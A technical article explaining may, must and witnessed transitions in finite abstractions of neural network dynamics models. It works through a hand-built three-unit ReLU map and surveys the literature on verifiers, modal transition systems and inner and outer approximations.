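# May and must transitions in finite abstractions of neural dynamics models

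## Neural dynamics models, cells and safety questions

A neural dynamics model is a neural network that predicts the next state of a system from its current state. The state is a list of numbers, such as the position and speed of a cart, and feeding the network its own predictions produces a forecast of any length. People who rely on such forecasts often want to know whether the model can ever reach an unsafe state. The states form a continuum, so nobody can check them one by one. A finite abstraction divides the continuum into finitely many regions, called cells, and connects them with arrows that represent steps of the model. A computer can then search the resulting graph completely. A may transition is an arrow for a step that has not been ruled out, while a must transition is an arrow for a step that is guaranteed, in the simplest case from every state in the starting cell.

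Neural dynamics models are common in robotics. One use is model-based control, where a planner tries out actions on the model before the robot moves. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) describe a planner that starts from the current state, rolls the network forward over a fixed horizon to look for a sequence of actions with low cost, and soon plans again from the robot's new state. They apply it to a robot that pushes a T-shaped object and to a quadrotor, and they remark that most planners of this type have no formal safety guarantee.

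Neural dynamics models can also serve as simulators. *Neural Robot Dynamics* (Xu, Heiden and colleagues, 2025) replaced the dynamics and contact solvers in a robotics simulator with a network. On a freely moving cart with a pole, the error in the pole's angle averaged 0.075 radians (less than five degrees) over 1,000 steps, or about 17 seconds. Control policies trained only in the learned simulator also worked on a real robot.

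"World model" is a broader term than "neural dynamics model". In *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it for any system that predicts how the relevant parts of the world change when a robot acts on them, from compact models with a few hidden variables to video generators. They warn that a generated video can look plausible and still get the contact between two objects wrong. The methods below suit compact models, for an arithmetic reason explained in the discussion of cells.

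### Runs and safety

The network f maps each state x in the set X to the next state x′ = f(x). The map is deterministic, so each state has exactly one successor. Many models also take a control input. If a fixed controller computes that input from the state, the network and controller together form a single map of the same form.

A run, which simulation researchers call a rollout, is an infinite sequence x₀, x₁, x₂, … in which each state is f applied to the previous one. *Sequential Physics-Constrained Neural Operator Forward Modeling for the Norne Reservoir System* (2026) defines rollouts this way for a learned one-step model of a reservoir. It also points out that after the first step the network's inputs are its own predictions, whose distribution can differ from that of its training data. A proof about the network's runs is therefore not by itself a proof about the physical system.

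A safety question specifies a set of initial states and a set of unsafe states. The model is safe if no run from the initial set ever enters the unsafe set, and unsafe if at least one run does. *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) uses the same definition for continuous-time models. One run that enters the unsafe set is enough to show that a model is unsafe, whereas a claim of safety covers infinitely many runs, each infinitely long.

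The length of the runs matters as much as their number. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, study systems in which neural networks choose the actions. For systems that piecewise-linear constraints can describe, they prove that questions about a fixed number of steps are decidable, but questions without a time limit are undecidable in general. Even decidable questions can take a long time to answer. In their experiment with agents that must reach landmarks, verification time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. A finite graph avoids both problems because the search stops once it has visited every reachable cell, and the result covers runs of any length. The hard part is building a graph from the network that can be trusted.

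### A map small enough to solve by hand

One example serves throughout. Its state is a single number between 0 and 4, and its map is

f(x) = 0.6 + 0.5·relu(x) + 3.5·relu(x − 1.5) − 4·relu(x − 2),

where relu(z), the usual building block of such networks, equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. This is a genuine neural network with one hidden layer of three units, although its weights are hand-picked and no training produced them. On [0, 4] it has three linear pieces:

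- f(x) = 0.6 + 0.5x for x from 0 to 1.5
- f(x) = 4x − 4.65 for x from 1.5 to 2
- f(x) = 3.35 for x from 2 to 4

The unsafe set is [3, 4].

Three states map to themselves: 1.2, 1.55 and 3.35. Near 1.2 the slope is 0.5, so each step halves the distance to 1.2 and runs settle there. Near 1.55 the slope is 4, so each step quadruples the distance from 1.55. A run from 1.54 goes to 1.51, then 1.39, 1.295, 1.2475, and on towards 1.2. A run from 1.6 goes to 1.75, 2.35 and then 3.35, which is unsafe. Every run that starts below 1.55 settles at 1.2, and every run that starts above it ends up in the unsafe set. A run that starts at 1.55 stays there, and that state counts as safe.

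The safe half has a short proof. The map sends [0, 1.55] to [0.6, 1.55], which lies inside the original interval, so a run that starts there can never leave. Hosseini and colleagues use the standard term "inductive invariant" for a set that contains the initial states and that no step of the system leads out of. Checking a single step is therefore enough for all time. However, 1.55 was found by inspecting the formula, which is not possible for a network with a hundred thousand weights.

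### Cells and three questions

A partition divides the state space into finitely many cells so that every state belongs to exactly one cell. The example has four cells, A = [0, 1), B = [1, 2), C = [2, 3) and D = [3, 4]. Cell D is exactly the unsafe set. Builders of partitions deliberately align cells with such sets. For instance, *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) requires every cell to lie either wholly inside or wholly outside each region of interest, so that the states in a cell are either all safe or all unsafe.

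The three questions are these. Is A safe, is B safe, and is C safe? In each case the cell in question serves as the initial set. The formula already gives the answers:

| Cell | Exact set of successors | Where its runs go | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = [0, 1) | [0.6, 1.1) | all settle at 1.2 | yes |
| B = [1, 2) | [1.1, 3.35) | up to 1.55 they stay out of D, above 1.55 they reach D | no |
| C = [2, 3) | {3.35} | all enter D in one step | no |
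| D = [3, 4] | {3.35} | all stay in D | unsafe by definition |

The answer is "no" for both B and C, but more than half of B is harmless, whereas no state of C is. A method that reports only "unsafe" does not show this difference.

Using more cells describes the system better but makes every computation heavier. With a single cell, the graph contains one arrow, from the whole space to itself, and excludes nothing, as *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (2025) points out. The number of cells grows steeply with the number of state variables. In *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) divide each of the three variables of a simple vehicle into ten intervals, which gives 1,000 cells. Six variables at the same resolution would need a million, and a video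 frame would need too many to be feasible.

### Enclosing a set of outputs

The second column of the table lists the images of cells, where the image of a cell is the set of all successors of its states. For a large network, the image is usually impossible to write down, so one works with over-approximations and under-approximations. An over-approximation contains every output and perhaps other points. An under-approximation contains only outputs, but perhaps not all of them.

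The image of C is the single point 3.35. A crude enclosure, found by bounding each of the three relu terms separately on [2, 3) and adding up the extremes, is the interval from −0.65 to 7.35. This is correct but nearly useless, because it contains the entire state space. The interval is too wide because separate bounds don't account for how the three terms rise together and cancel. Verifiers, the tools that compute guaranteed enclosures, differ mainly in how much of this excess width they avoid.

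Under-approximations take little computation by comparison. Running the network on 1.6 and 1.95 gives 1.75 and 3.15, so {1.75, 3.15} is a tiny under-approximation of the image of B.

Over-approximations and under-approximations support opposite conclusions. If an over-approximation of the image of A stays below 3, however loose it is otherwise, then no state of A enters D in one step. If an under-approximation of the image of B contains a point of D, then some state of B enters D in one step. Neither inference is valid with the other kind of approximation. For example, the loose enclosure of the image of C contains 0.5, but no state of C maps to 0.5.

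### What a graph proves and what a test finds

For the safety argument to work, the graph must have an arrow from one cell to another whenever some state in the first steps into the second. Peper and colleagues state this condition in terms of images, requiring the image of each cell to lie inside the union of the cells its arrows lead to. Every run then traces a path in the graph, because an arrow joins the cells containing each pair of consecutive states. If no path from the initial cells reaches an unsafe cell, no run from those cells reaches the unsafe set. This holds even if the graph has surplus arrows beyond those required.

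Missing arrows can make an unsafe model appear safe. Peper and colleagues count them among the typical errors of inexperienced model-builders. A graph built only from sampled steps is prone to them because sampling can overlook a step that few states take.

Yang, Mo and colleagues (2024) give the nearest published construction for a neural dynamics model in *A Transition System Abstraction Framework for Neural Network Dynamical System Models*. They divide the working region of a trained network into cells, enclose each cell's image with a reachability tool, and draw an arrow to every cell the enclosure meets. They tried this on models of human handwriting. The resulting graph contains every real step that stays within the region. They then propose deleting some arrows from a cell to itself when recorded traces leave the cell quickly, after which the graph is no longer guaranteed to contain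 every real step. This doesn't affect plain safety, because an arrow from a cell to itself leads to no new cell. It can affect other questions, such as whether every run eventually leaves the cell, because the graph could miss a real run that stays there.

A path to an unsafe cell is much weaker evidence of danger than the absence of a path is of safety. In the example, 0.9 steps to 1.05 and 1.95 steps to 3.15, so the arrows from A to B and from B to D both represent real transitions. They form a path from A to D, yet A is safe. The states of B that can be reached from A in one step lie between 1 and 1.1, while the states of B that jump straight to D start at 1.9125, so no run takes both arrows. The graph doesn't show where in B a run is, and that position determines whether it can jump to D.

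Such a path is a false alarm, which *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) calls a "spurious" counterexample. This one arises even though every image in the table is exact, so a better verifier would not remove it. Loose enclosures add more false alarms. For example, the crude interval for C would add an arrow from C to A, although no state in C moves to A. Abate and colleagues state that, for over-approximations in general, the concrete model is safe if the abstract one is, but may also be safe when the abstract one is not.

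Tests have the opposite strength, because a single run can show that a behavior occurs. If the network starts at 1.95 and enters D, that settles the question about B. Finding no such run doesn't settle it, since, as Dijkstra remarked, program testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* adds that a function with finitely many inputs can be tested on all of them. This exception covers the toy map on a computer, where 32-bit arithmetic has about a billion numbers between 0 and 4, few enough to test each one. With three state variables, there are around 10²⁷ combinations, which is too many to test.

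The reliability of testing depends on where the unsafe initial states lie. Random tests starting in B would easily find a violation, since 45 percent of B leads to D. If the initial set were instead [1, 1.551], the unsafe part would be only 0.001 wide, and a hundred starting points drawn uniformly would all miss it with a probability of about 83 percent. Even a run from 1.551, the worst state in the set, passes through 1.554, 1.566, 1.614, 1.806 and 2.574 before it reaches 3.35 at the sixth step, so a tester who stopped every run after five steps would never see a violation, regardless of the number of runs.

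Every test of cell A passes, but the four-cell graph still has a path from A to D, so someone without the formula could not yet say whether A is safe. A single test disproves the safety of cell C, but it doesn't show whether only one state fails or all of them do. Settling that requires a guarantee about every state of C, which a must transition provides.

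## What may, witnessed and must transitions assert

A may transition is a step that nobody has ruled out, a witnessed transition is one that at least one state in the starting cell takes, and a must transition is one that every state in the starting cell takes. The arrows for all three look alike, so whoever builds a graph from a network has to record which kind each arrow represents.

The definitions come from work on programs and process specifications, but they require only a set of states and a successor relation, so they apply unchanged to a neural dynamics model.

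### Definitions

Write x → x′ when x′ is a successor of x. In the general theory a state can have several successors, or none. Three claims about cells a and b then differ only in their use of "some" and "every":

- There is a real transition from a to b if some state in a has a successor in b (∃x ∈ a ∃x′ ∈ b: x → x′).
- There is a forward must transition from a to b if every state in a has a successor in b (∀x ∈ a ∃x′ ∈ b: x → x′).
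- There is a backward must transition from a to b if every state in b has a predecessor in a (∀x′ ∈ b ∃x ∈ a: x → x′).

*Abstraction for Falsification* (Ball, Kupferman and Yorsh, 2005) uses must+ for forward must transitions and must− for backward ones. Papers that need only the forward kind, such as *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2013), call it "must". Either kind implies a real transition, because every cell contains at least one state.

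A real transition from a to b is witnessed once someone has found a concrete state in a with a successor in b. The toy map takes 0.9 to 1.05, so 0.9 is a witness for the transition from A to B. A transition can be real without being witnessed if nobody has tried the right state yet.

The term "may transition" has two meanings. In *Tri-Modal Under-Approximation for Test Generation*, Bride, Julliand and Masson (2015) draw a may transition if and only if at least one concrete step exists. Ball and colleagues also require an arrow wherever a concrete step exists, but they allow additional arrows with no step behind them. With a network, one usually has to settle for this weaker meaning, since a verifier's enclosure of the image f(a) can overlap b merely because it is too wide. A may transition is then an arrow that the verifier could not rule out. The arrows in the handwriting graph of Yang and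 colleagues are of this kind.

Ball and colleagues allow a must transition only where the guarantee holds, but they don't require one everywhere it holds. A must transition can therefore always be left out, whereas leaving out a may transition can hide a real step.

Godefroid, Huth and Jagadeesan (2001), in *Abstraction-based Model Checking using Modal Transition Systems*, show how both rules work out when a tool gives up. They compute the arrows of a program's graph by putting two questions to a theorem prover:

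- Can some state in a step into b? If so, there is a may transition.
- Does some state in a have no successor in b? If not, there is a must transition.

When the prover returns no answer to a query, the method treats the answer as "yes". The graph then has too many may transitions and too few must transitions, but neither error leads to a false conclusion. A loose enclosure of a network's outputs has the same two effects. The crude interval for cell C adds may transitions that are not real. Every state of C does step into D, but the interval can't prove this because it isn't contained in D.

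### Forward without backward, and backward without forward

Ball and colleagues use the program x := x − 3, where x is an integer, to show that the two kinds of must transition differ. The transition from the cell x > 6 to itself is a backward must transition, because any x′ above 6 has the predecessor x′ + 3, which is also above 6. It is not a forward must transition, because 7, 8 and 9 step to 4, 5 and 6, which lie outside the cell.

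The other cell of this partition, x ≤ 6, gives the opposite result. Every state in it steps to another state in it, so its transition to itself is a forward must transition. It is not a backward must transition, because the only predecessor of 6 is 9, which lies outside the cell. Some states do step from x > 6 to x ≤ 6, but that transition is neither a forward nor a backward must transition, because only 7, 8 and 9 take it and they reach only 4, 5 and 6.

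With a backward must transition from a to b, any state of b can be the end point, because every state of b has a predecessor in a. If only one state of b is faulty and nobody knows which, a backward must transition still reaches it, whereas an ordinary real transition might miss it. Thomas Ball proposed backward must transitions in 2004, and he and his colleagues later adopted them for finding errors. This use does not require a guarantee about every state of a, because one concrete failing state is enough to show an error.

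### One sample is not a must transition

Running the network on one concrete state in the abstract state *a* establishes a witnessed transition, but not a forward must transition unless it is the only concrete state in *a*.

The term "under-approximation" fits both the graph of must transitions and the graph of witnessed transitions, which makes it easy to overlook that they support different conclusions about runs. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu apply the term to the must graph because it can miss behaviors of the concrete system but contains only guaranteed ones. The witnessed graph can also miss real transitions, and it contains no false ones. But Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu point out that any sequence of actions in the must graph is also possible in the concrete system. This is not true of the witnessed graph, since the false alarm from A through B to D consists of two witnessed steps.

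Recording these two witnessed steps as forward must transitions would imply that every state of A steps into B and every state of B steps into D, so all of A would reach the unsafe set within two steps. But A is safe, and both samples were correct. The only error was labeling the steps as must transitions.

More samples do not turn a witnessed transition into a must transition. A fifth of the states in A step into B, but ten points drawn uniformly from A all stay in A with a probability of about 11 percent, which could persuade a tester that A leads only to itself. Every sample from cell C lands on 3.35, and the forward must transition from C to D does exist, but the samples don't prove it. C contains about 4.2 million numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, so a million tests leave at least three quarters of them untried.

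A sample can, however, refute a forward must transition. The step from 0.9 to 1.05 leaves A, so A has no forward must transition to itself. Refuting a backward must transition from a to b takes a verifier, because it requires showing that some state of b has no predecessor in a. For example, if a verifier shows that the image of A lies between 0.6 and 1.1, then the state 0.5 in A has no predecessor in A, so A has no backward must transition to itself.

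### What changes when the model is deterministic

Since f(x) is the only successor of x, "every state in a has a successor in b" means that f(x) lies in b for every x in a, or f(a) ⊆ b. All the claims turn into relations between the image f(a) and the cell b:

| Claim about a and b | Condition for a deterministic f | What establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| may transition | the verifier's enclosure of f(a) overlaps b | the enclosure itself |
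| real transition | f(a) overlaps b | one sample |
| forward must transition | f(a) ⊆ b | an enclosure of f(a) that lies inside b |
| backward must transition | b ⊆ f(a) | a proof that f(a) covers all of b |

A forward must transition is a universal claim about a network's outputs on a region, which is the kind of claim that verifiers prove. The proof doesn't require a witness, but once the claim is proved, any state in the region can serve as one.

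Because cells don't overlap, f(a) can lie inside only one of them. Each cell of a deterministic model therefore has at most one outgoing forward must transition, and if it has one, it has no other real transition. In a system with free choices, a cell can have more than one. Bride and colleagues give an example with natural-number variables x and y, in which one event picks any numbers a and b with b < a and sets x to a and y to b + 5. Whatever the state before the event, the result can be x > y or x ≤ y. Every state in the starting cell therefore has a successor in both resulting cells, so the starting cell has a forward must transition to each. A neural dynamics model with a freely chosen control input can also have several forward must transitions from one cell.

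Because each state in a deterministic model has only one successor, forward must transitions are scarce in coarse partitions. A cell whose image straddles a boundary has none, even though every state in the cell has a successor. Such a cell can still have a hyper-must transition, a weaker guarantee that leads from one cell to a set of cells. *Expressiveness and Completeness in Abstraction* (2012) describes its version as a guaranteed step to some member of the set, without specifying in advance which one.

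Backward must transitions are scarce for another reason. The condition b ⊆ f(a) requires the image of a to have at least as much volume as b. If all cells have the same volume and the network shrinks volumes everywhere, as an accurate model of a damped mechanical system would, every image is too small and the graph has no backward must transitions. Enclosures can't prove the condition directly because they over-approximate f(a), and finitely many samples alone can't prove it because they cover only finitely many points of b.

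### The seven transitions of the example

The four cells of the toy map allow sixteen possible arrows. Seven of them are real:

| Transition | States that take it | States that it reaches | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → A | [0, 0.8) | [0.6, 1) | real, neither must |
| A → B | [0.8, 1) | [1, 1.1) | real, neither must |
| B → B | [1, 1.6625) | [1.1, 2) | real, neither must |
| B → C | [1.6625, 1.9125) | [2, 3), all of C | backward must |
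| B → D | [1.9125, 2) | [3, 3.35) | real, neither must |
| C → D | [2, 3), all of C | {3.35} | forward must |
| D → D | [3, 4], all of D | {3.35} | forward must |

A forward must transition means that every state of the starting cell steps into the target cell, and a backward must transition means that every state of the target cell is reached from some state of the starting cell. The shape of the map determines which of these holds. The map is constant on C and D, so it sends each of these cells to a single point in D. On the upper part of B the slope is 4, so the map stretches a strip of width 0.25 over the full width of C. Every state of C is therefore reached from some state of B; for example, 2.7 is reached from 1.8375.

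Only a quarter of B steps into C, so this backward must transition doesn't show what a typical state of B does. The forward must transition from C to D applies to every state of C. It shows that all of them fail, which a single test of C did not establish.

The classification treats states as real numbers, but on a computer the backward must transition from B to C no longer holds. The strip from 1.6625 to 1.9125 contains about 2.1 million 32-bit numbers, while C contains about 4.2 million, so roughly half or more of the numbers in C have no predecessor in B. The forward must transitions still hold, because a small rounding error in 3.35 doesn't move it out of D. Anyone who claims a backward must transition for a network therefore has to decide whether the claim is about the mathematical function or the program that computes it.

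### Modal transition systems and their relatives

These graphs are based on the modal transition system, which *A modal process logic* (Larsen and Thomsen, 1988) introduced for specifications, before it was used for abstraction. It is a graph with two sets of arrows, may and must, in which every must arrow is also a may arrow. Larsen's *Modal Specifications* describes may arrows as the transitions that are admissible in an implementation and must arrows as the ones that are necessary. A must arrow in a specification is therefore a requirement on a system yet to be built, whereas in an abstraction of a trained network it is a claim, possibly false, about a function that already exists.

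In *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking*, Godefroid (2013) credits Dams, Gerth and Grumberg (1997), and an earlier thesis by Dams, with pioneering abstractions that preserve both properties of all runs and properties of some run. Their mixed transition systems drop the rule that every must transition is also a may transition. Godefroid notes that some mixed systems then fit no complete system. For a network, a forward must transition without a may transition would mean that a verifier had excluded a step and also proved that every state takes it. One of the two results must be wrong, perhaps because of a rounding error, so checking the rule can catch mistakes with little computation. A witness for a transition that the verifier has excluded reveals the same sort of mistake.

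Bruns and Godefroid (1999), in *Model Checking Partial State Spaces with 3-Valued Temporal Logics*, represent missing information in the labels of states. A Kripke structure is a graph whose states carry labels such as "unsafe", each either true or false. In their partial Kripke structures, a label can also be unknown. In the toy partition, "unsafe" is never unknown, because D is exactly the unsafe set. If the unsafe set began at 3.5 instead, "unsafe" would be unknown in D.

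Godefroid defines a Kripke modal transition system as a set of states S, a set of labels P, a set of may arrows, a set of must arrows that are all also may arrows, and a function L that assigns true, false or unknown to each label in each state. Without labels it is a modal transition system, and if the must and may arrows coincide it is a partial Kripke structure. One can translate each of the three into the others, so the choice between them is largely a matter of convenience.

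In 2001, Godefroid, Huth and Jagadeesan turned the theory into an automatic procedure for building a modal transition system from a program. They showed that computing the must transitions has the same worst-case complexity as computing the may transitions. Ball and colleagues then added a third set, of backward must transitions, and called the result a ternary modal transition system. Both must sets have to be subsets of the may set.

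None of these models represents witnessed transitions separately. Godefroid and colleagues read a must arrow as "true", a may arrow that is not a must arrow as "unknown", and a missing arrow as "false". The transition from A to B is therefore "unknown", although everything about it is known: the state 0.9 takes it and the state 0.1 does not. "Unknown" covers both a step that nobody has been able to confirm and a step that some states take and others do not. A graph of a network should distinguish these cases, most simply by storing witnessed transitions as an additional set of arrows. Another possibility is to use more truth values. *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues, 2023) treats may/must abstraction as a special case of a multi-valued logic.

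### The order "less complete than"

A graph is useful only if it stands in the right relation to the network. Godefroid defines that relation for any two Kripke modal transition systems, an abstract one and a more detailed one. The abstract system is less complete than the detailed one if one can pair their states so that every pair meets three conditions:

- Wherever a label is true or false in the abstract state, it has the same value in the detailed state.
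- For every must arrow out of the abstract state, the detailed state has a must arrow that leads to a paired state.
- For every may arrow out of the detailed state, the abstract state has a may arrow that leads to a paired state.

Must transitions carry over from the abstract system to the detailed one, and may transitions carry over from the detailed system to the abstract one. Some authors call this relation refinement and state it in the opposite direction, saying that the detailed system refines the abstract one.

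The network itself counts as the most detailed system, because each of its steps x → f(x) is both a may arrow and a must arrow. If each state x is paired with the cell that contains it, the condition on must arrows requires that, whenever the graph has a must arrow from a to b, every x in a has its successor in b. This is the definition of a forward must transition. The condition on may arrows requires a may arrow from the cell of x to the cell of f(x) for every x, so the graph cannot miss a real step. Labeling the witnessed transition from A to B as a must transition would violate the condition on must arrows, because the state 0.1 in A would need a successor in B but steps to 0.65.

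These conditions concern only successors. For ternary systems, Ball and colleagues add two conditions on predecessors. Every may transition into a detailed state has to have a counterpart into its abstract partner, and every backward must transition into an abstract state has to have a counterpart into its detailed partner. When cells are paired with states as before, the second condition becomes the definition of a backward must transition.

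The order is useful because adding detail to a system can turn "unknown" into true or false but can't change an answer that is already definite. Godefroid reports, from his work with Bruns, that one system is less complete than another exactly when every formula of a certain temporal logic that is true or false in the less complete system has the same value in the more complete one.

Three graphs of the toy map illustrate the order. The least informative has all sixteen may transitions and no must transitions. It is a correct abstraction of any map on these four cells, and it proves almost nothing. The second graph comes from the crude method of bounding each relu term separately. This method happens to give the exact images of A and B, apart from their end points, but its intervals for C and D are equally wide and both overlap every cell. The graph therefore has thirteen may transitions,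 six of them not real, and still no forward must transitions. The third graph uses exact images, which leave seven may transitions and prove two forward must transitions, from C to D and from D to D. Each graph is less complete than the next, and all three are less complete than the network. The graphs share the same cells, so the whole gain comes from tighter bounds on the network's outputs.

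## Getting each kind of transition from verifiers and samples

Labeling the arrow from a cell a to a cell b takes a verifier and a falsifier. The verifier can exclude the arrow or prove that it is a forward must transition. The falsifier searches for a witness, which is one concrete state with a given behavior, for instance by sampling at random or following gradients.

### The labeling procedure

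For a single pair of cells, the procedure has five steps:

1. Use the verifier to compute an enclosure E of the image f(a).
2. If E does not overlap b, no state of a steps into b, so leave the arrow out.
3. If E lies inside b, every state of a steps into b, so label the arrow forward must.
4. Otherwise, draw a may arrow and search a for a state x with f(x) in b. If the search finds one, store x as the witness.
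5. If the search finds nothing, keep the arrow as a may transition without a witness.

The enclosure depends only on a, so a graph with 1,000 cells and a million pairs needs only 1,000 enclosures. Peper and colleagues build their may transitions in one loop over the cells, enclosing each cell's image and drawing an arrow to every cell the enclosure meets. The containment test and the search are additions that follow from the definitions. Samples can also be drawn per cell rather than per pair, since each x in a is a witness for exactly one arrow, the one to the cell that contains f(x).

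In the toy map, a tight enclosure of the image of A is [0.6, 1.1]. It does not overlap C or D, so there are no arrows from A to C or D. It overlaps A and B but lies inside neither, so we search for a sample to witness each remaining arrow. The state 0.5 steps to 0.85, which is in A, and the state 0.9 steps to 1.05, which is in B. For C, a tight enclosure is the single point 3.35. It lies inside D, so the arrow from C to D is forward must, the other three arrows from C are absent, and we need no samples for C.

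Samples from a that land outside b are worth recording too, because a single one rules out a forward must transition from a to b. An arrow is settled once one sample lands inside b and another lands outside it, because some states take the arrow and some don't. If every sample lands inside b but the verifier's enclosure extends beyond b, the arrow might still be forward must, and a tighter bound could prove it.

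### When the bound is loose

The crude interval for C came from interval arithmetic, the cheapest verifier. On [2, 3) the calculation is:

| Term | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5·relu(x) | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3.5·relu(x − 1.5) | 1.75 | 5.25 |
| −4·relu(x − 2) | −4 | 0 |
| Sum | −0.65 | 7.35 |

The lowest sum uses x = 2 in the second and third rows and x = 3 in the fourth, but x can't have both values in a single state. The procedure draws may transitions from C to all four cells, and the first sample finds a witness for the one to D. Sampling can't remove the three false transitions, because a failed search doesn't distinguish a rare witness from a nonexistent one. The procedure also misses the must transition to D, so the graph shows that some state of C is unsafe but no longer shows that all of them are.

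One remedy is to split the input. On a piece of C with width h, the same arithmetic gives the interval from 3.35 − 4h to 3.35 + 4h. This interval fits inside D when h is at most 0.0875, so twelve equal pieces are enough to prove the must transition. The pieces do not have to become cells of the graph, because proving the transition for every piece proves it for C. *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (2023) illustrates the same remedy on a larger scale by bounding one function with two different formulas, before and after dividing the input set into 1,024 sections.

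The other remedy is to keep track of how the terms depend on x. All three relu units are active on C, so the multiples of x add up to 0.5 + 3.5 − 4 = 0 and only the constant 3.35 remains. A verifier that carries such linear relations through the layers gets the exact answer without splitting. In a larger network, some units will be active on only part of a cell. Fast verifiers over-approximate those units, so their bounds are again somewhat too wide.

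Shrinking the network also makes the analysis faster but less precise. In *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020) merge neurons within a layer and replace the weights of merged connections with intervals. Each interval is the range of the original weights multiplied by the number of neurons merged at the connection's source. Without this multiplication, the merged network can miss true outputs. In their counterexample, the original network turns an input of 1 into 2, but the merged network returns 1. On a collision-avoidance network, keeping more neurons took longer and gave tighter output ranges. Different ways of merging to the same number of neurons could also give noticeably different ranges.

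The shape of the enclosure matters less for must transitions than for may transitions. Peper and colleagues first enclose the image in an axis-aligned box, then test the cells that the box meets against a tighter polytope, because a map that shears or folds a cell leaves much of the box empty. The polytope can remove false may transitions, but it cannot add a forward must transition if the cells are boxes and the first box was already as small as possible, since an image lies inside a box-shaped cell only if its smallest enclosing box does.

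### Solvers that decide a transition outright

A complete verifier either proves that no x in a has f(x) in b or returns such an x as a witness, so one query can replace separate runs of a verifier and a falsifier. For a relu network, the solver writes each unit as a linear constraint with two cases and searches through the combinations. For the arrow from B to D, the case x < 1.5 gives outputs of at most 1.35, which are too low to reach D. The case x ≥ 1.5 requires 4x − 4.65 ≥ 3, so the solver returns some x from 1.9125 upward.

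A second query checks whether some x in a has f(x) outside b, as in the theorem-prover method of Godefroid, Huth and Jagadeesan. Together, the two answers classify any pair as absent, partial or forward must. The queries can take a lot of computing time because verifying a deep network is NP-complete, as *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) notes. In the worst case, the number of combinations doubles with each additional relu unit.

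*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2021) builds abstract graphs from queries of this kind. Its network is a policy that picks actions in states made of integers, and known rules determine what each action does, so the paper is a precedent for work on neural dynamics models, not an example of it. For each pair of abstract states, the method checks whether the first contains a state where the policy picks a given action and that action leads into the second. It tries easier queries first. One checks whether the policy ever picks the action in the first abstract state, and if it never does, no arrow for that action leaves that abstract state. Another simplifies the query by letting the integers vary continuously.

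A "yes" from a simplified query does not guarantee a witness, since the continuous version can place a car at position 2.5 on a grid of whole numbers. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same asymmetry for verifiers that replace the network with a smaller over-approximation. If the smaller network has no solution, neither does the original, but a solution for the smaller network may be spurious, in which case the verifier has to refine that network and try again. Running the original network once on the proposed state shows whether it is a witness.

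Other tools return a region of witnesses. *PREMAP* (2024) approximates the preimage of a target set, which is all the states in an input box that the network sends into the target. For B and D, the exact preimage is [1.9125, 2), or 8.75 percent of B. Every state in an under-approximation of the preimage is a witness, so if the under-approximation fills the cell, the arrow is forward must.

### Covering a cell from inside

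Proving a backward must transition from a to b requires an under-approximation (or inner approximation) of the image of a. If b lies inside this approximation, every state of b has a predecessor in a.

Goubault and Putot (2021), in *Tractable higher-order under-approximating AE extensions for non-linear systems*, express the difference through the order of the quantifiers. A set Z encloses the image if for every x in the cell there is a z in Z with f(x) = z. It lies inside the image if for every z in Z there is an x in the cell with f(x) = z. Both kinds of set can come from the same calculation. Take an interval with center c and radius r, and suppose that the steepness of f, its slope without the sign, stays between m and M. The mean-value theorem then gives

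- an inner approximation from f(c) − m·r to f(c) + m·r
- an outer approximation from f(c) − M·r to f(c) + M·r

The paper's example is f(x) = x² − x on [2, 3]. The value at the center is 3.75 and the slope lies between 3 and 5, so the inner interval is [2.25, 5.25] and the outer one is [1.25, 6.25]. The exact image is [2, 6].

The calculation gives an inner interval of only [1.1, 1.6] when applied to all of B in the toy map, where the slope is between 0.5 and 4. That interval contains no state of C. Halving B gives an upper half where the slope is exactly 4, the center 1.75 maps to 2.35, and the inner interval is [1.35, 3.35]. This covers C and proves the backward must transition. The lower half isn't needed, because a cell covers everything that any part of it covers. If the slope could be zero anywhere in the piece, m would be zero and the inner interval would shrink to a point or vanish.

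With several variables, outer intervals for each output still combine into a valid outer box, but inner intervals do not combine into a valid inner box. For example, the map that sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₁) covers the full range of each output, but its image is only a diagonal line. Goubault and Putot avoid this problem by assigning each input variable to one output. Each output must then be able to reach every value in its interval by varying its own inputs, whatever values the other inputs take. This works best when each variable's next value depends mainly on its current value, as in a model with short time steps. In such a model, however, the image of a cell stays close to the cell, so it can hardly cover a different cell of the same size.

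Goubault and Putot's *RINO* describes a tool that computes inner and outer sets for systems with neural network controllers. In a discrete-time benchmark with a car on a hill, the inner intervals after 75 steps were about half as wide as the outer ones for both position and speed. In a four-variable benchmark, two of the inner intervals were empty, and in one of the two-variable benchmarks, both were empty. Rough bounds make outer sets too large and inner sets too small, and an inner set can shrink until it is empty.

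RINO requires differentiable activation functions such as the sigmoid, so it cannot handle relu networks. *UR4NNV* (2024) under-approximates the output sets of relu networks, which are unions of too many polytopes to compute exactly. One linear piece can be enough for a single transition, as the upper half of B shows.

### Boundaries and rounding

Verifiers usually return closed sets, but the cells of a partition cannot all be closed without sharing their edges. Suppose we split A at 0.8. The states in [0, 0.8) step into [0.6, 1), which does not intersect B. A verifier that treats [0, 0.8) as closed returns [0.6, 1], which intersects B only at 1, so the procedure makes the safe error of adding a may arrow that no state takes.

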